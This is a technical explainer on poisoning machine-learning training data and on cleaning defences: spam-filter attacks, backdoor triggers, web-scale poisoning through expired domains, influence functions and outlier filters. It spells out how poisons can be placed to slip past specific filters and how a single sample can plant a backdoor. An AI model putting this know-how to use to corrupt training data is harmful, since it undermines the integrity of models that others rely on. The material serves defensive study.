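# Cleaning poisoned training data: how it changes the decision boundary a model learns, and when it restores robustness

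## What data poisoning is and what cleaning is meant to restore

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker only has to get some bad examples into the training set and doesn't need to break into the finished model. Defenders can respond with sanitisation, which means deleting, relabelling or down-weighting suspect training samples in the hope that a model trained on the cleaned data behaves like one trained only on honest data. Researchers first studied poisoning in spam filters and other simple classifiers more than fifteen years ago, and the problem now extends to image networks and language models trained on much of the public web.

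### A spam filter that learns from its users

Suppose an email service lets users mark any message as spam or not spam. Each marked message becomes a training sample with an input (the message) and a label (the user's verdict). A classifier is a function that takes a new message and outputs one of the two labels. Suppose the service's classifier uses only the number of links in the message, $x_1$, and the number of times the recipient's name appears, $x_2$. It computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and outputs "spam" when the score is above zero.

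Training chooses $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ to make the training loss small. The training loss adds up how badly the score disagrees with the label over all the training samples. After training, the messages with a score of zero form a straight line in the plane of links and names. This line is the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other.

Now some spammers open accounts and mark their own link-heavy messages as not spam. Each false report puts a "not spam" label far on the spam side of the line, where it adds a lot to the loss. Training reduces the total loss by shifting the line towards more links, so some spam that the filter used to catch now gets through. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts of this sort against Gmail between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

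Most classifiers use far more than two numbers, and a neural network computes its own. Its layers turn the input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and only the final step draws a boundary among those vectors. The space they occupy, usually taken at the last layer before classification, is called the feature space. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) splits a model into a feature extractor and a classifier that uses its output. If the defender downloads a ready-made extractor and trains only the classifier, poison can move the boundary, but the clean inputs stay where they were in feature space. If the defender trains everything from scratch, poison can also change where the inputs lie, so the old and new boundaries can no longer be compared in one fixed space.

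### What an attacker can change, and to what end

The attacker in the spam example changed labels. Adding samples is often easier, since, as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out, an outsider usually has no access to an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data for it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed in 2008 how far such an outsider can get. Their target was SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that gives every word $w$ a raw spam score:

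$$P(w) = \frac{r_{\text{spam}}}{r_{\text{spam}} + r_{\text{legit}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{spam}}$ is the fraction of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $r_{\text{legit}}$ is the same fraction for legitimate emails. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message.

Each attack email contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words or, in another version, the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. Each email therefore adds one to the spam count of every word it contains. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 2 of 5,000 spam emails, which gives it a raw score of 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails, its spam count is 103 and its score is 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, also starts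 at 0.09 but reaches only 0.23, so the attack mostly affects rarer words. With 101 attack emails added to a training set of 10,000, Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the spam filter on.

That is a poison fraction of 1%. The poison fraction, often written ε, is the number of poisons (samples that the attacker added or altered) divided by the number of clean training samples. It can mislead because it ignores how large each sample is. For example, the dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages but held more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

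An attacker can also perturb features, altering a sample's content slightly without changing its label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes image poisons that look unchanged to a person but whose feature vectors have moved close to that of a quite different image. The labels on these images are still correct. An attack is called clean-label when a human would judge every poison's label to be correct. The dictionary emails also fit that description, because they were in fact spam.

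Attacks also differ in their aims. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's overall test error, as the dictionary emails did. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind too. In their example, a contractor wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder, so he sends the victim spam containing the rival's company and product names. When the attacker sent 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the classification changed for 60% of the targets.

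In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants poisons that share a pattern, called the trigger, and all carry the label the attacker wants. In the spam example, the attacker might put the same odd string of characters into many messages and report them all as not spam, until the string alone is enough to get a message through the filter. The filter still treats mail without the string as it did before.

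### Who can reach the training data

The large datasets used to train image and language models are almost as open to strangers as a spam filter's incoming mail. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images is expensive and risks copyright claims, so everyone who uses such a list has to download the images themselves. Web domains expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later downloads from it will contain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the cost of this attack for ten datasets. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images and captions, would have cost about 60 dollars a year. They bought a few of the domains, served no images from them, and logged over 800 dataset downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

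Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because training sets use periodic snapshots of it. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is still standing when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the snapshot schedule and the usual delay before a revert to estimate that a well-timed attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. They expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

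Carlini and colleagues searched two of the web-scale image datasets for traces of an attack through expired domains and found none; the one suspicious domain was serving advertisements. Poisoning of smaller systems is better documented. Besides the Gmail campaigns, Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to skew Google's image search.

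In 2026 people began recruiting publicly for web-scale poisoning. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January, offers links to faulty code, which website owners can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, considered it uncertain how many sites would join and how easily the companies could filter the material out. By August a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The success AdNews describes is a false report of Donald Trump's death in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. This is weak evidence about training, because a search summary can repeat a page the system has just retrieved.

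These campaigns mostly aim at general damage, which may be harder to achieve than a specific mistake. AI companies filter and review their data before training, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes. Large models also tolerate a lot of random error in their data, but a tiny amount of deliberately designed error can produce a specific mistake. For language models, this may take fewer than 300 files, according to Anand (2026) in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*.

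### What cleaning does

If the email service suspects some of its users' reports, it can delete the suspect messages from the training set or relabel them, for instance by having staff read them and overrule the user. It can also keep the messages but multiply each one's contribution to the training loss by a weight below one, so that they affect the boundary less. A weight of zero is equivalent to deletion. Bursztein recommends that services cap the number of examples any one user can contribute, or give each user's reports less weight as that user submits more of them.

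Not every operation suits every attack. Relabelling does nothing against the dictionary emails, because their labels are already correct. Nelson and colleagues proposed deletion instead. Their defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, tests how adding each email to the training set affects the classifier and leaves out the emails that do a lot of harm.

A defender can clean data before or during training. Before training, the defender changes the dataset once, then trains the model as usual. The usual tool is a filter, which scores every sample, for example by its distance from other samples with the same label, and deletes the most suspicious. (The spam filter is the classifier that this kind of filter protects.) During training, the defender can use signals that exist only then, such as how quickly the loss on a sample falls, and can revise the weights as training goes on. Goldblum and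 colleagues also list methods that repair a model after training, but these are not sanitisation because they don't change the data.

### Two meanings of robustness

A model is robust to poisoning when the poison in its training data no longer has its effect, meaning that overall error is back to normal, the targeted message arrives, and the trigger does nothing. Adversarial robustness instead means that the model keeps its correct prediction when someone deliberately makes a small change to a test input. Bursztein describes a Gmail spammer who put a list of reputable web domains in a part of the email that recipients never saw, to make the message look respectable to the classifier. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, because the spammer had not tampered with it.

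A model can regain robustness to poisoning without gaining any adversarial robustness. At best, sanitisation produces the model that unpoisoned data would have produced, and that model may already be easy to fool. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that nobody had an effective defence against imperceptible changes to the inputs of deep networks, a problem that affected networks whether or not they were poisoned. An image classifier can therefore lose its backdoor entirely and still misread a photograph in which someone has altered a few pixels. Conversely, training a network to withstand tiny changes need not erase a backdoor with a conspicuous trigger, such as a sticker.

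### Measuring a recovery

Experiments on sanitisation report some mix of four measurements, and each can look good while something else is wrong.

| Measurement | What it counts | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test error on clean data | Share of untampered test inputs that the model gets wrong | A targeted attack or a backdoor still works |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attacker's intended output appears | Ordinary accuracy has dropped |
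| Filter recall | Share of all poisons that the filter removes | The poisons left over are enough for the attack |
| Clean data removed | Share of the honest samples that the filter deletes | The poison is still there |

Carlini and colleagues give an example of the first two rows. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. An error on one image would not noticeably change an average over thousands of test images.

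A defence that works perfectly can still discard much of the clean data. To stop the expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can discard any image that no longer matches. They tried this on an older dataset of 3.3 million images. Of the 2.9 million still online, 1.8 million (about 62%) failed the check. Websites often resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hash just as an attack would.

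Of the four, filter recall sounds most like a direct measure of how clean the data is, but it measures only the fraction of the poison that a filter removes, and the boundary depends on what remains. If a filter catches 90% of 1,000 dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes, the 100 left are about as many as made SpamBayes useless in the experiment. Poisons also differ in how much they shift the boundary, and the ones a filter misses may be the ones that shift it most. A filter with 100% recall may still delete the legitimate messages closest to the boundary, and training on the rest could then put the boundary somewhere the full set of legitimate messages would not have.

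Recall is also hard to use in practice, because computing it requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know because they planted those samples, but the email service does not. The service also cannot compute an attack success rate unless it can guess what the attacker wanted. It can, however, keep a trusted set, a small collection of samples that it has verified by other means. Bursztein advises building this set from known attacks and normal content, and launching a new classifier only if it classifies the set correctly. This check detects a shift in the decision boundary only if the shift changes how messages in the set are classified.

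## How a single training point moves a decision boundary, and what removing it does

### A boundary between two averages

With one feature and a very simple classifier, we can calculate the effect of each poison and each cleaning step directly. The classifier puts the decision boundary midway between the means of the two classes' training points. The negative class has 95 points at −1.8 and 5 at −5.8, so its mean is −2. The positive class has 100 points at +2. The boundary is therefore at 0, and the classifier labels everything below it negative.

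An attacker adds six poisoned points at +20 with negative labels. The negative mean rises to (−200 + 120)/106, or about −0.75, and the boundary moves to about +0.62. All 200 clean points are still on the correct side. The errors occur among new inputs between 0 and 0.62, which the model used to classify as positive and now classifies as negative.

In general, adding $m$ poisons at position $x$ to a class with $n$ points and mean $\mu$ moves the boundary by

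$$\frac{m(x-\mu)}{2(n+m)}$$

The shift is proportional to the distance $x-\mu$, which the formula does not limit. A single poisoned point at +402 would put the boundary at +2, where the positive class lies.

Suppose the defender responds by deleting outliers, meaning every point more than 3 units from the mean of its labelled class. This is a one-dimensional version of the filter that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) call the L2 defence in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The next section examines that defence. The six poisons are almost 21 units from the negative mean, so the filter deletes them all. It also deletes the five clean points at −5.8, which are about 5 units away. The remaining negative points are all at −1.8, and the boundary ends up at +0.10. The filter would have caused this shift even without poisoning, because the five points at −5.8 are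 3.8 units from the clean mean.

Suppose the attacker instead puts the six poisoned points at +1. Without cleaning, they move the boundary only to about +0.085. They are 2.8 units from the negative mean, so they pass the filter, which again deletes the five clean points on the other side. The boundary then moves to +0.18, so the defender would have done better not to filter the data.

The filter still limits the damage. If all six poisoned points sit at the same spot, they can pass the filter only up to about +1.18, which puts the boundary at +0.19. Whether the filter is worth using therefore depends on what the attacker would have done without it.

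The defender could also keep the poisons at +20 and relabel them as positive. The negative mean then returns to −2, but the positive mean rises to 3.02, which puts the boundary at +0.51, almost as far off as before. The new labels may well be right, since +20 is far on the positive side, but the points are abnormal for either class. They are 22 units from the honest negative mean and 18 units from the honest positive mean. Relabelling works much better on the poisons at +1, which would be ordinary positive points.

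| Training data | Cleaning | Negative mean | Positive mean | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest points only | None | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest points only | Filter | −1.80 | 2.00 | +0.10 |
| Six poisons at +20 | None | −0.75 | 2.00 | +0.62 |
| Six poisons at +20 | Filter | −1.80 | 2.00 | +0.10 |
| Six poisons at +20 | Poisons given half weight | −1.36 | 2.00 | +0.32 |
| Six poisons at +20 | Poisons relabelled | −2.00 | 3.02 | +0.51 |
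| Six poisons at +1 | None | −1.83 | 2.00 | +0.08 |
| Six poisons at +1 | Filter | −1.63 | 2.00 | +0.18 |
| Six poisons at +1 | Poisons relabelled | −2.00 | 1.94 | −0.03 |

### Gradients in balance

Most classifiers don't compute means, but the same reasoning applies to any model trained by minimising a loss. The mean is itself an example, because it is the value of $\mu$ that minimises the sum of the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i-\mu)^2$ over the points $x_i$. The gradient of a loss is its rate of change as the parameters change, and here the gradient for one point is $\mu - x_i$. At the minimum these gradients sum to zero, so the points above the mean balance those below it.

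Write $\theta$ for all the parameters of a model, $z_i$ for a training sample with its label, and $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ for the loss on that sample. If training reaches a minimum $\hat\theta$ of a smooth loss, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)=0$$

Each sample's pull on the parameters is the negative gradient of its loss, which points in the direction that reduces that loss fastest. Many models also include regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which adds its own pull. Deleting a sample removes its pull, and the parameters move until the remaining pulls balance again. Down-weighting a sample removes part of its pull. Relabelling it replaces the pull with a new one, so it can move the boundary further than deletion.

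Logistic regression, which turns a linear score $\theta^\top x$ into a probability, shows how much this depends on the loss. For a sample with features $x$ and label $y$ (+1 or −1), the pull is $y\,x$ multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. A sample that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence has a pull of $0.01x$. If the same sample were mislabelled, its pull would be $0.99x$ in the opposite direction. So if the example above had used logistic regression instead of the midpoint rule, the poisons at +20 would have had almost no pull after relabelling, because the model would already be confident that they were positive. Abnormal features still matter when a relabelled sample remains hard to classify.

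Changing a sample's label in logistic regression changes its pull by exactly $x$, whatever the model's confidence. Deleting the sample changes the pull by $x$ times the probability the model gives to the label the sample doesn't carry. If a poisoned model gives a poison's false label a probability of 90%, deleting that poison removes a pull of only $0.1x$, while relabelling it has ten times the effect. The larger effect helps if the new label is right, but does harm if the defender has relabelled a clean sample by mistake.

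### Points with no pull

In a support vector machine (SVM), many training points have no pull at all. An SVM is a classifier that tries to leave a gap, called the margin, on either side of its boundary. A linear SVM computes a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term favours a wide margin. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for any point on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and $C$ sets how much the hinge loss counts. At the minimum,

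$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i y_i x_i,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C$$

The weight of point $i$ in the boundary is $\alpha_i$. Points correctly classified and outside the margin have $\alpha_i=0$, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls them reserve points. The others are support vectors. Those exactly on the edge of the margin usually have a weight between 0 and $C$, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have the maximum weight, $C$.

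Deleting a reserve point removes a term that was already zero, so the old $w$ and $b$ still balance the pulls of the remaining points. Because the objective is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), they also still minimize it, and the boundary does not move. The exception is when the training objective averages the hinge loss over the samples, as in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. Deleting any point then raises the share of each remaining point relative to the penalty on $w$, which can shift the boundary slightly.

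An SVM with $C=1$ trained on the unpoisoned points in the example puts its boundary at +0.1, midway between the nearest points of the two classes at −1.8 and +2. The five points at −5.8 are reserve points, so the filter that shifted the midpoint boundary by deleting them would not move the SVM's boundary.

Even the six poisons at +20 would leave the boundary at +0.1. They are on the wrong side, so each has the full weight of 1, but the many points at −1.8 and +2 have enough unused weight between them to cancel the poisons' pull. The boundary would start to move only if the poisons were beyond about +61. Real data seldom has so many points exactly on the edge of the margin, so a real SVM may have much less unused weight to cancel the pull. Also, $C$ limits only the weight $\alpha_i$, so the pull, $\alpha_i x_i$, still grows with distance.

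### One optimised point

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how much a single training point can affect an SVM. In its experiments, SVMs learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Each SVM trained on 100 images, so one poisoned image was 1% of the data. The poisoned image began as a copy of a real one with its label flipped. A search procedure then changed its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the SVM's hinge loss on a separate set of 500 images. The procedure recomputed the SVM after every step.

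With the flipped copy in the training set, the error rate was 2–5% before the search and 15–20% after it. The search also visibly changed the images. For example, the lower part of a 7 labeled as a 1 straightened, which made the digit look more like a 1.

The search works only while the poison is a support vector. Its gradient is multiplied by the poison's own weight $\alpha$, so if the poison moves into the region of reserve points, where $\alpha$ is zero, the gradient becomes zero and the search stops. For a linear SVM there is also no best position for the poison, since the loss can keep rising as it moves further away. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to confine the poison to a bounded region, and in a two-dimensional test it moved to the corner of that region. A distance filter imposes a similar bound.

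These results came from small training sets and selected runs. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned points and averaged over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with their share of the training data but varied a lot from run to run. Their attacker also knew the whole training set and chose the poisoned points' label, which they acknowledged would often be unrealistic.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) later proved that an attacker who knows less can still plant a backdoor in a linear classifier with one poisoned sample. The attacker doesn't need to see any of the other training samples, only to know general facts such as the number of samples, the training method and how far the data extends from the origin.

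The simplest case is a feature that clean data never uses, such as a pixel that is always black. Clean samples don't affect the weight for that pixel, so a single poisoned sample with the pixel lit can set it. If the pixel's value in that sample exceeds $1/\sqrt{C}$, the SVM learns to give the sample the attacker's chosen label. Clean inputs have zero in that pixel, so the poison doesn't change their scores or the test error on clean data. Deleting the poisoned sample returns the weight to zero.

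If honest samples also have a component along the poison's direction, the guarantee requires the poison to be much farther from the origin, so that it outweighs the combined pull of all the other samples. The distance must be at least $n\tau R$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $R$ is the radius of the honest data, and $\tau$ bounds how closely any honest sample aligns with the poison. With 10,000 samples and $\tau=0.05$, that is 500 times the radius. In experiments on real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues needed far smaller poisons than in the worst case, but they did not test whether outlier filters would catch these poisons.

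### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining to test every possible deletion quickly becomes impossible. There are about 99 billion ways to choose 6 points from the 206 in the poisoned example. A fast exact shortcut is also unlikely. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) proves that, even for the simplest kind of SVM, it is NP-complete to choose a fixed number of points to delete so that the rest have the widest possible margin. This means that no efficient exact method exists for that problem unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

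Influence functions offer an approximation. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The formula follows from the balance of gradients. Before the deletion of a sample $z$, all the gradients add up to zero, so the gradients of the remaining samples add up to $-\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. If the parameters now move by a small amount $\Delta$, the sum changes by roughly $nH\Delta$, where $H$ describes how the average loss curves. Setting the new sum to zero and solving for $\Delta$ gives

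$$\hat\theta_{\text{deleted}}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of trained parameters, $\hat\theta_{\text{deleted}}$ is the vector that retraining without $z$ would give, and $n$ is the number of training samples. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the change in gradient from removing $z$ into a movement of the parameters. The movement is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving that way raises the loss on the other samples very little.

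For relabelling, let $z$ be the sample with its old label and $z'$ the same sample with its new one. The estimate is then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{relabelled}}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\bigl(\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta\ell(z',\hat\theta)\bigr)$$

The first gradient accounts for removing the old pull and the second for adding the new one. To estimate whether a test input would cross the boundary, the defender multiplies the estimated parameter change by the gradient of that input's score. In a linear classifier, that gradient is the input's features.

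In the midpoint example, where $H$ is 1, the formula predicts that deleting one of the six poisons at +20 will move the boundary back by 0.098, and the actual move is 0.099. Koh and Liang made the same comparison for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They deleted 500 influential images one at a time, retrained each time, and found that the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

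They also tried the method on a model with a known flaw. The model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, and its training set of about 20,000 patients included only four children, three of whom had returned. It misclassified many of the children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. A few unusual samples can dominate a prediction when no others constrain the model in the same direction, and an attacker wants poisoned samples to be in that position.

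Influence can also help a defender decide which labels to check. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then ranked the emails by how much deleting each one would raise the loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with those that had the highest training loss.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used the estimate to look for the smallest set of training labels whose reversal would change a given prediction. For many test inputs, the set was less than 2% of the training data. They retrained logistic regression models with the new labels, and the prediction flipped in 51% to 87% of the cases where the method had found such a set, depending on the dataset. These sets were smaller than those found by deleting samples, which fits the larger change in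 pull that relabelling causes.

### When the estimate fails

The formula approximates the effect of a small change, so it is less accurate when a large group of points is deleted. For all six poisons at +20, it predicts that the midpoint boundary will move back by 0.587, but the true figure is 0.623. The estimate is too low because $H$ still includes the deleted points' contribution. In this example, deleting a fraction $p$ of a class, all from the same spot, moves the boundary $1/(1-p)$ times as far as estimated, so the estimate is 6% too low for the six poisons and would be 50% too low if poison made up half the class.

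Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, used influence functions to estimate the effect of removing groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data in five datasets. The estimates usually understated the effect, sometimes by a lot, but ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. A good ranking may be enough for filtering, which only requires choosing which samples to delete first.

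A worse problem arises when points can stand in for one another. In the SVM trained on the honest points, 95 of which lie at −1.8, deleting any one of those 95 changes nothing because the other 94 hold the boundary in place. Deleting all 95 moves the boundary from +0.1 to −1.9, even though their individual effects add up to zero. An attacker can exploit this by planting near-copies of a poisoned point, so that each looks harmless when the defender tests it alone.

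In models with many parameters, the standard estimate can be wrong even for a single deletion. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that it often understated the effect of deletions in logistic regression when the number of features was close to or above the number of samples. Their correction divides each sample's estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ is the sample's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its direction that comes from the sample itself. The correction raises the estimate by about 1% for one poison in the midpoint example, where $h$ is 1/106, but multiplies it by ten for a sample with $h=0.9$.

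This matters for poisoning because a mislabelled sample in an unusual direction can have high leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled image, such as a car labelled as a truck, to a training set and estimated the effect of deleting it. The standard formula underestimated the effect, while the corrected formula came close. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the standard formula even ranked the groups in the wrong order. They did not expect the corrected formula to be a secure defence in general.

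SVMs need a different fix because the hinge loss has a corner where its derivative is undefined. Away from the corner its second derivative is zero, so $H$ does not reflect how close a support vector is to the point where it would stop affecting the boundary. Koh and Liang found that the formula greatly overestimated the effect of deletions. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

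Deep networks violate these assumptions more severely. The formula assumes that the gradients sum to zero, but training usually stops before they do. The loss also has many minima, and retraining without one sample may end at a different minimum for reasons unrelated to that sample. $H$ may have no inverse, in which case researchers add a damping term that changes the quantity they are estimating. In a large network, $H$ is also too big to compute exactly.

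Koh and Liang's influence estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with actual retraining on a network that had not finished training, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates became less accurate as networks grew. On a small dataset of flower measurements, widening a network's layers from 8 to 50 units reduced the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Regularisation also affected the estimates, as one network had a correlation of 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it.

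Retraining without a sample is a noisy test of that sample's effect, because networks trained on identical data still differ with their random starting point and the order of the samples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this on a small network that predicted a property of concrete. For single deletions, random runs varied so much that predicted and actual outcomes were almost uncorrelated. The effect of a deletion became visible only in averages over many runs. A defender who deletes a suspect sample, retrains once and sees a prediction change therefore learns little about that sample.

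In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical rule or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. This showed which sentences had taught the model the property, and they checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highest. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. The study used ordinary, unpoisoned text. If poison behaves similarly, a filter that deletes the text these methods rank highest would remove some clean passages on related subjects and leave some of the poison in place.

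## Filters that delete outliers, and the guarantees they give linear classifiers

### The first filters

In 2008, the models that security researchers worried about were small enough to train many times, and two groups built filters that compare models trained on different samples.

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, cleaned the training data of anomaly sensors for computer networks. Such a sensor learns a model of normal traffic and raises an alert for anything else, so if its training traffic contains an attack, it learns to treat that attack as normal. They cut about 500 hours of traffic into slices of 3 to 5 hours and trained a separate "micro-model" on each slice. Every micro-model voted on every packet, and the filter deleted packets that too many micro-models labeled abnormal. An attack that occurs in only a few slices corrupts only a few micro-models, and the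 rest outvote them. If the filter deletes packets that more than 60% of the micro-models label abnormal, it can catch an attack that has corrupted fewer than 40% of them.

The average detection rate rose about fivefold after cleaning. But the method assumes that each attack is rare and brief, and an attacker who sends the same packets throughout the training period would corrupt most of the micro-models. Cretu and colleagues suggested that separate sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic, since fooling all of them at once would be harder.

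Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues designed for SpamBayes, tests each email more directly. It draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random, trains the spam filter with and without the suspect email, and counts how many more of the 50 test emails are misclassified when the suspect email is included. It averages this count over five draws. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures rejected every dictionary email and no ordinary spam.

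The test was small, with 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the attack. The defence also failed against the targeted attack. The 50 test emails don't include the one the attacker wants to block, so the poison looks no more harmful than other spam.

### Five ways to score an outlier

Most filters score how unusual each sample is, without retraining the model. Koh and colleagues compared five such scores. For each, the defender computes the scores from the whole training set, poison included, deletes the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. A filter's feasible set is the set of input-label pairs it lets through.

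In the table, $\mu_y$ is the centroid (the mean) of the samples labelled $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centroid of the other class.

| Filter | Score of a sample $(x,y)$ | Boundary movement it limits | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere, or L2 | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | Large shifts caused by a few remote points | Poison at the edge of the sphere |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | Shifts along the line between the centroids | Poison far off to the side, which tilts the boundary |
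| Loss | Loss of a model trained on the uncleaned data | Shifts caused by points the model still gets badly wrong | Poison that the model has already fitted |
| SVD | Length of the part of $x$ outside the data's main directions | Tilts towards features that honest data barely use | Poison that stays within the main directions |
| k-NN | Distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour | Shifts caused by isolated points | Poison in tight groups |

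The sphere and slab filters complement each other. The sphere filter limits a poisoned point's distance equally in every direction. The slab filter limits distance only along the line between the two centroids, where it can set a much tighter limit, but a poisoned point can still lie any distance away at right angles to that line.

The loss filter works a little like the slab, except that training determines the direction. Its weakness is that once poisoned points have moved the boundary far enough to be on the side that matches their labels, their loss is small and the filter keeps them.

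The SVD filter is named after singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to leave 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained. This filter could catch the one-poison backdoor that brightens an always-black pixel, because clean images never vary in that direction. But a strong enough poison can make its own direction one of the main ones, and its score then drops to almost zero. Neither the SVD score nor the k-NN score uses the label, so flipping a clean image's label doesn't raise either score.

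The choice of score can decide whether a filter helps. In the earlier midpoint example, the negative class had 95 honest points at −1.8, five more at −5.8, and six poisons at +20. Koh and colleagues used the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour as the k-NN score. Each poison has five others in the same place, so its score is zero. Each honest point at −5.8 has only four others in the same place, so its fifth neighbour is 4 units away. Deleting 5% of the class therefore removes the five honest points at −5.8 and none of the poison, and the boundary moves from +0.62 to +0.75. The sphere filter would rank the six poisons first, but 5% of 106 points is only five. One poison would remain, and the boundary would be at +0.11.

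Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness when they attacked SVMs with poison designed to evade filters. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines filter recall with precision (the share of deleted samples that are poison) and equals 1 for a perfect filter. The loss and k-NN filters both scored below 0.1. DBSCAN, a clustering method that keeps the largest dense region of each class and deletes everything else, performed best in most cases.

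### From a filter to a guarantee

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do to a linear classifier trained on filtered data. They assume the attacker knows the clean training set and the defence, and can add poisoned samples but cannot change existing ones.

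Let $D_c$ be the $n$ clean samples, $D_p$ the $\epsilon n$ poisoned samples and $F$ the feasible set. For now, suppose the poison cannot change $F$. The defender trains on the samples inside $F$ and obtains the parameters $\hat\theta$. Write $L(\theta;D)$ for the sum of the losses on a dataset $D$. The goal is to bound the loss on new test data, which the argument does in steps.

The first step replaces the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, $\tfrac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c)$. This requires the first assumption, that the training set is large enough and the model regularised enough for the two losses to be close.

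The second step adds the loss on the poison that survives the filter. No loss is negative, so this can only raise the total:

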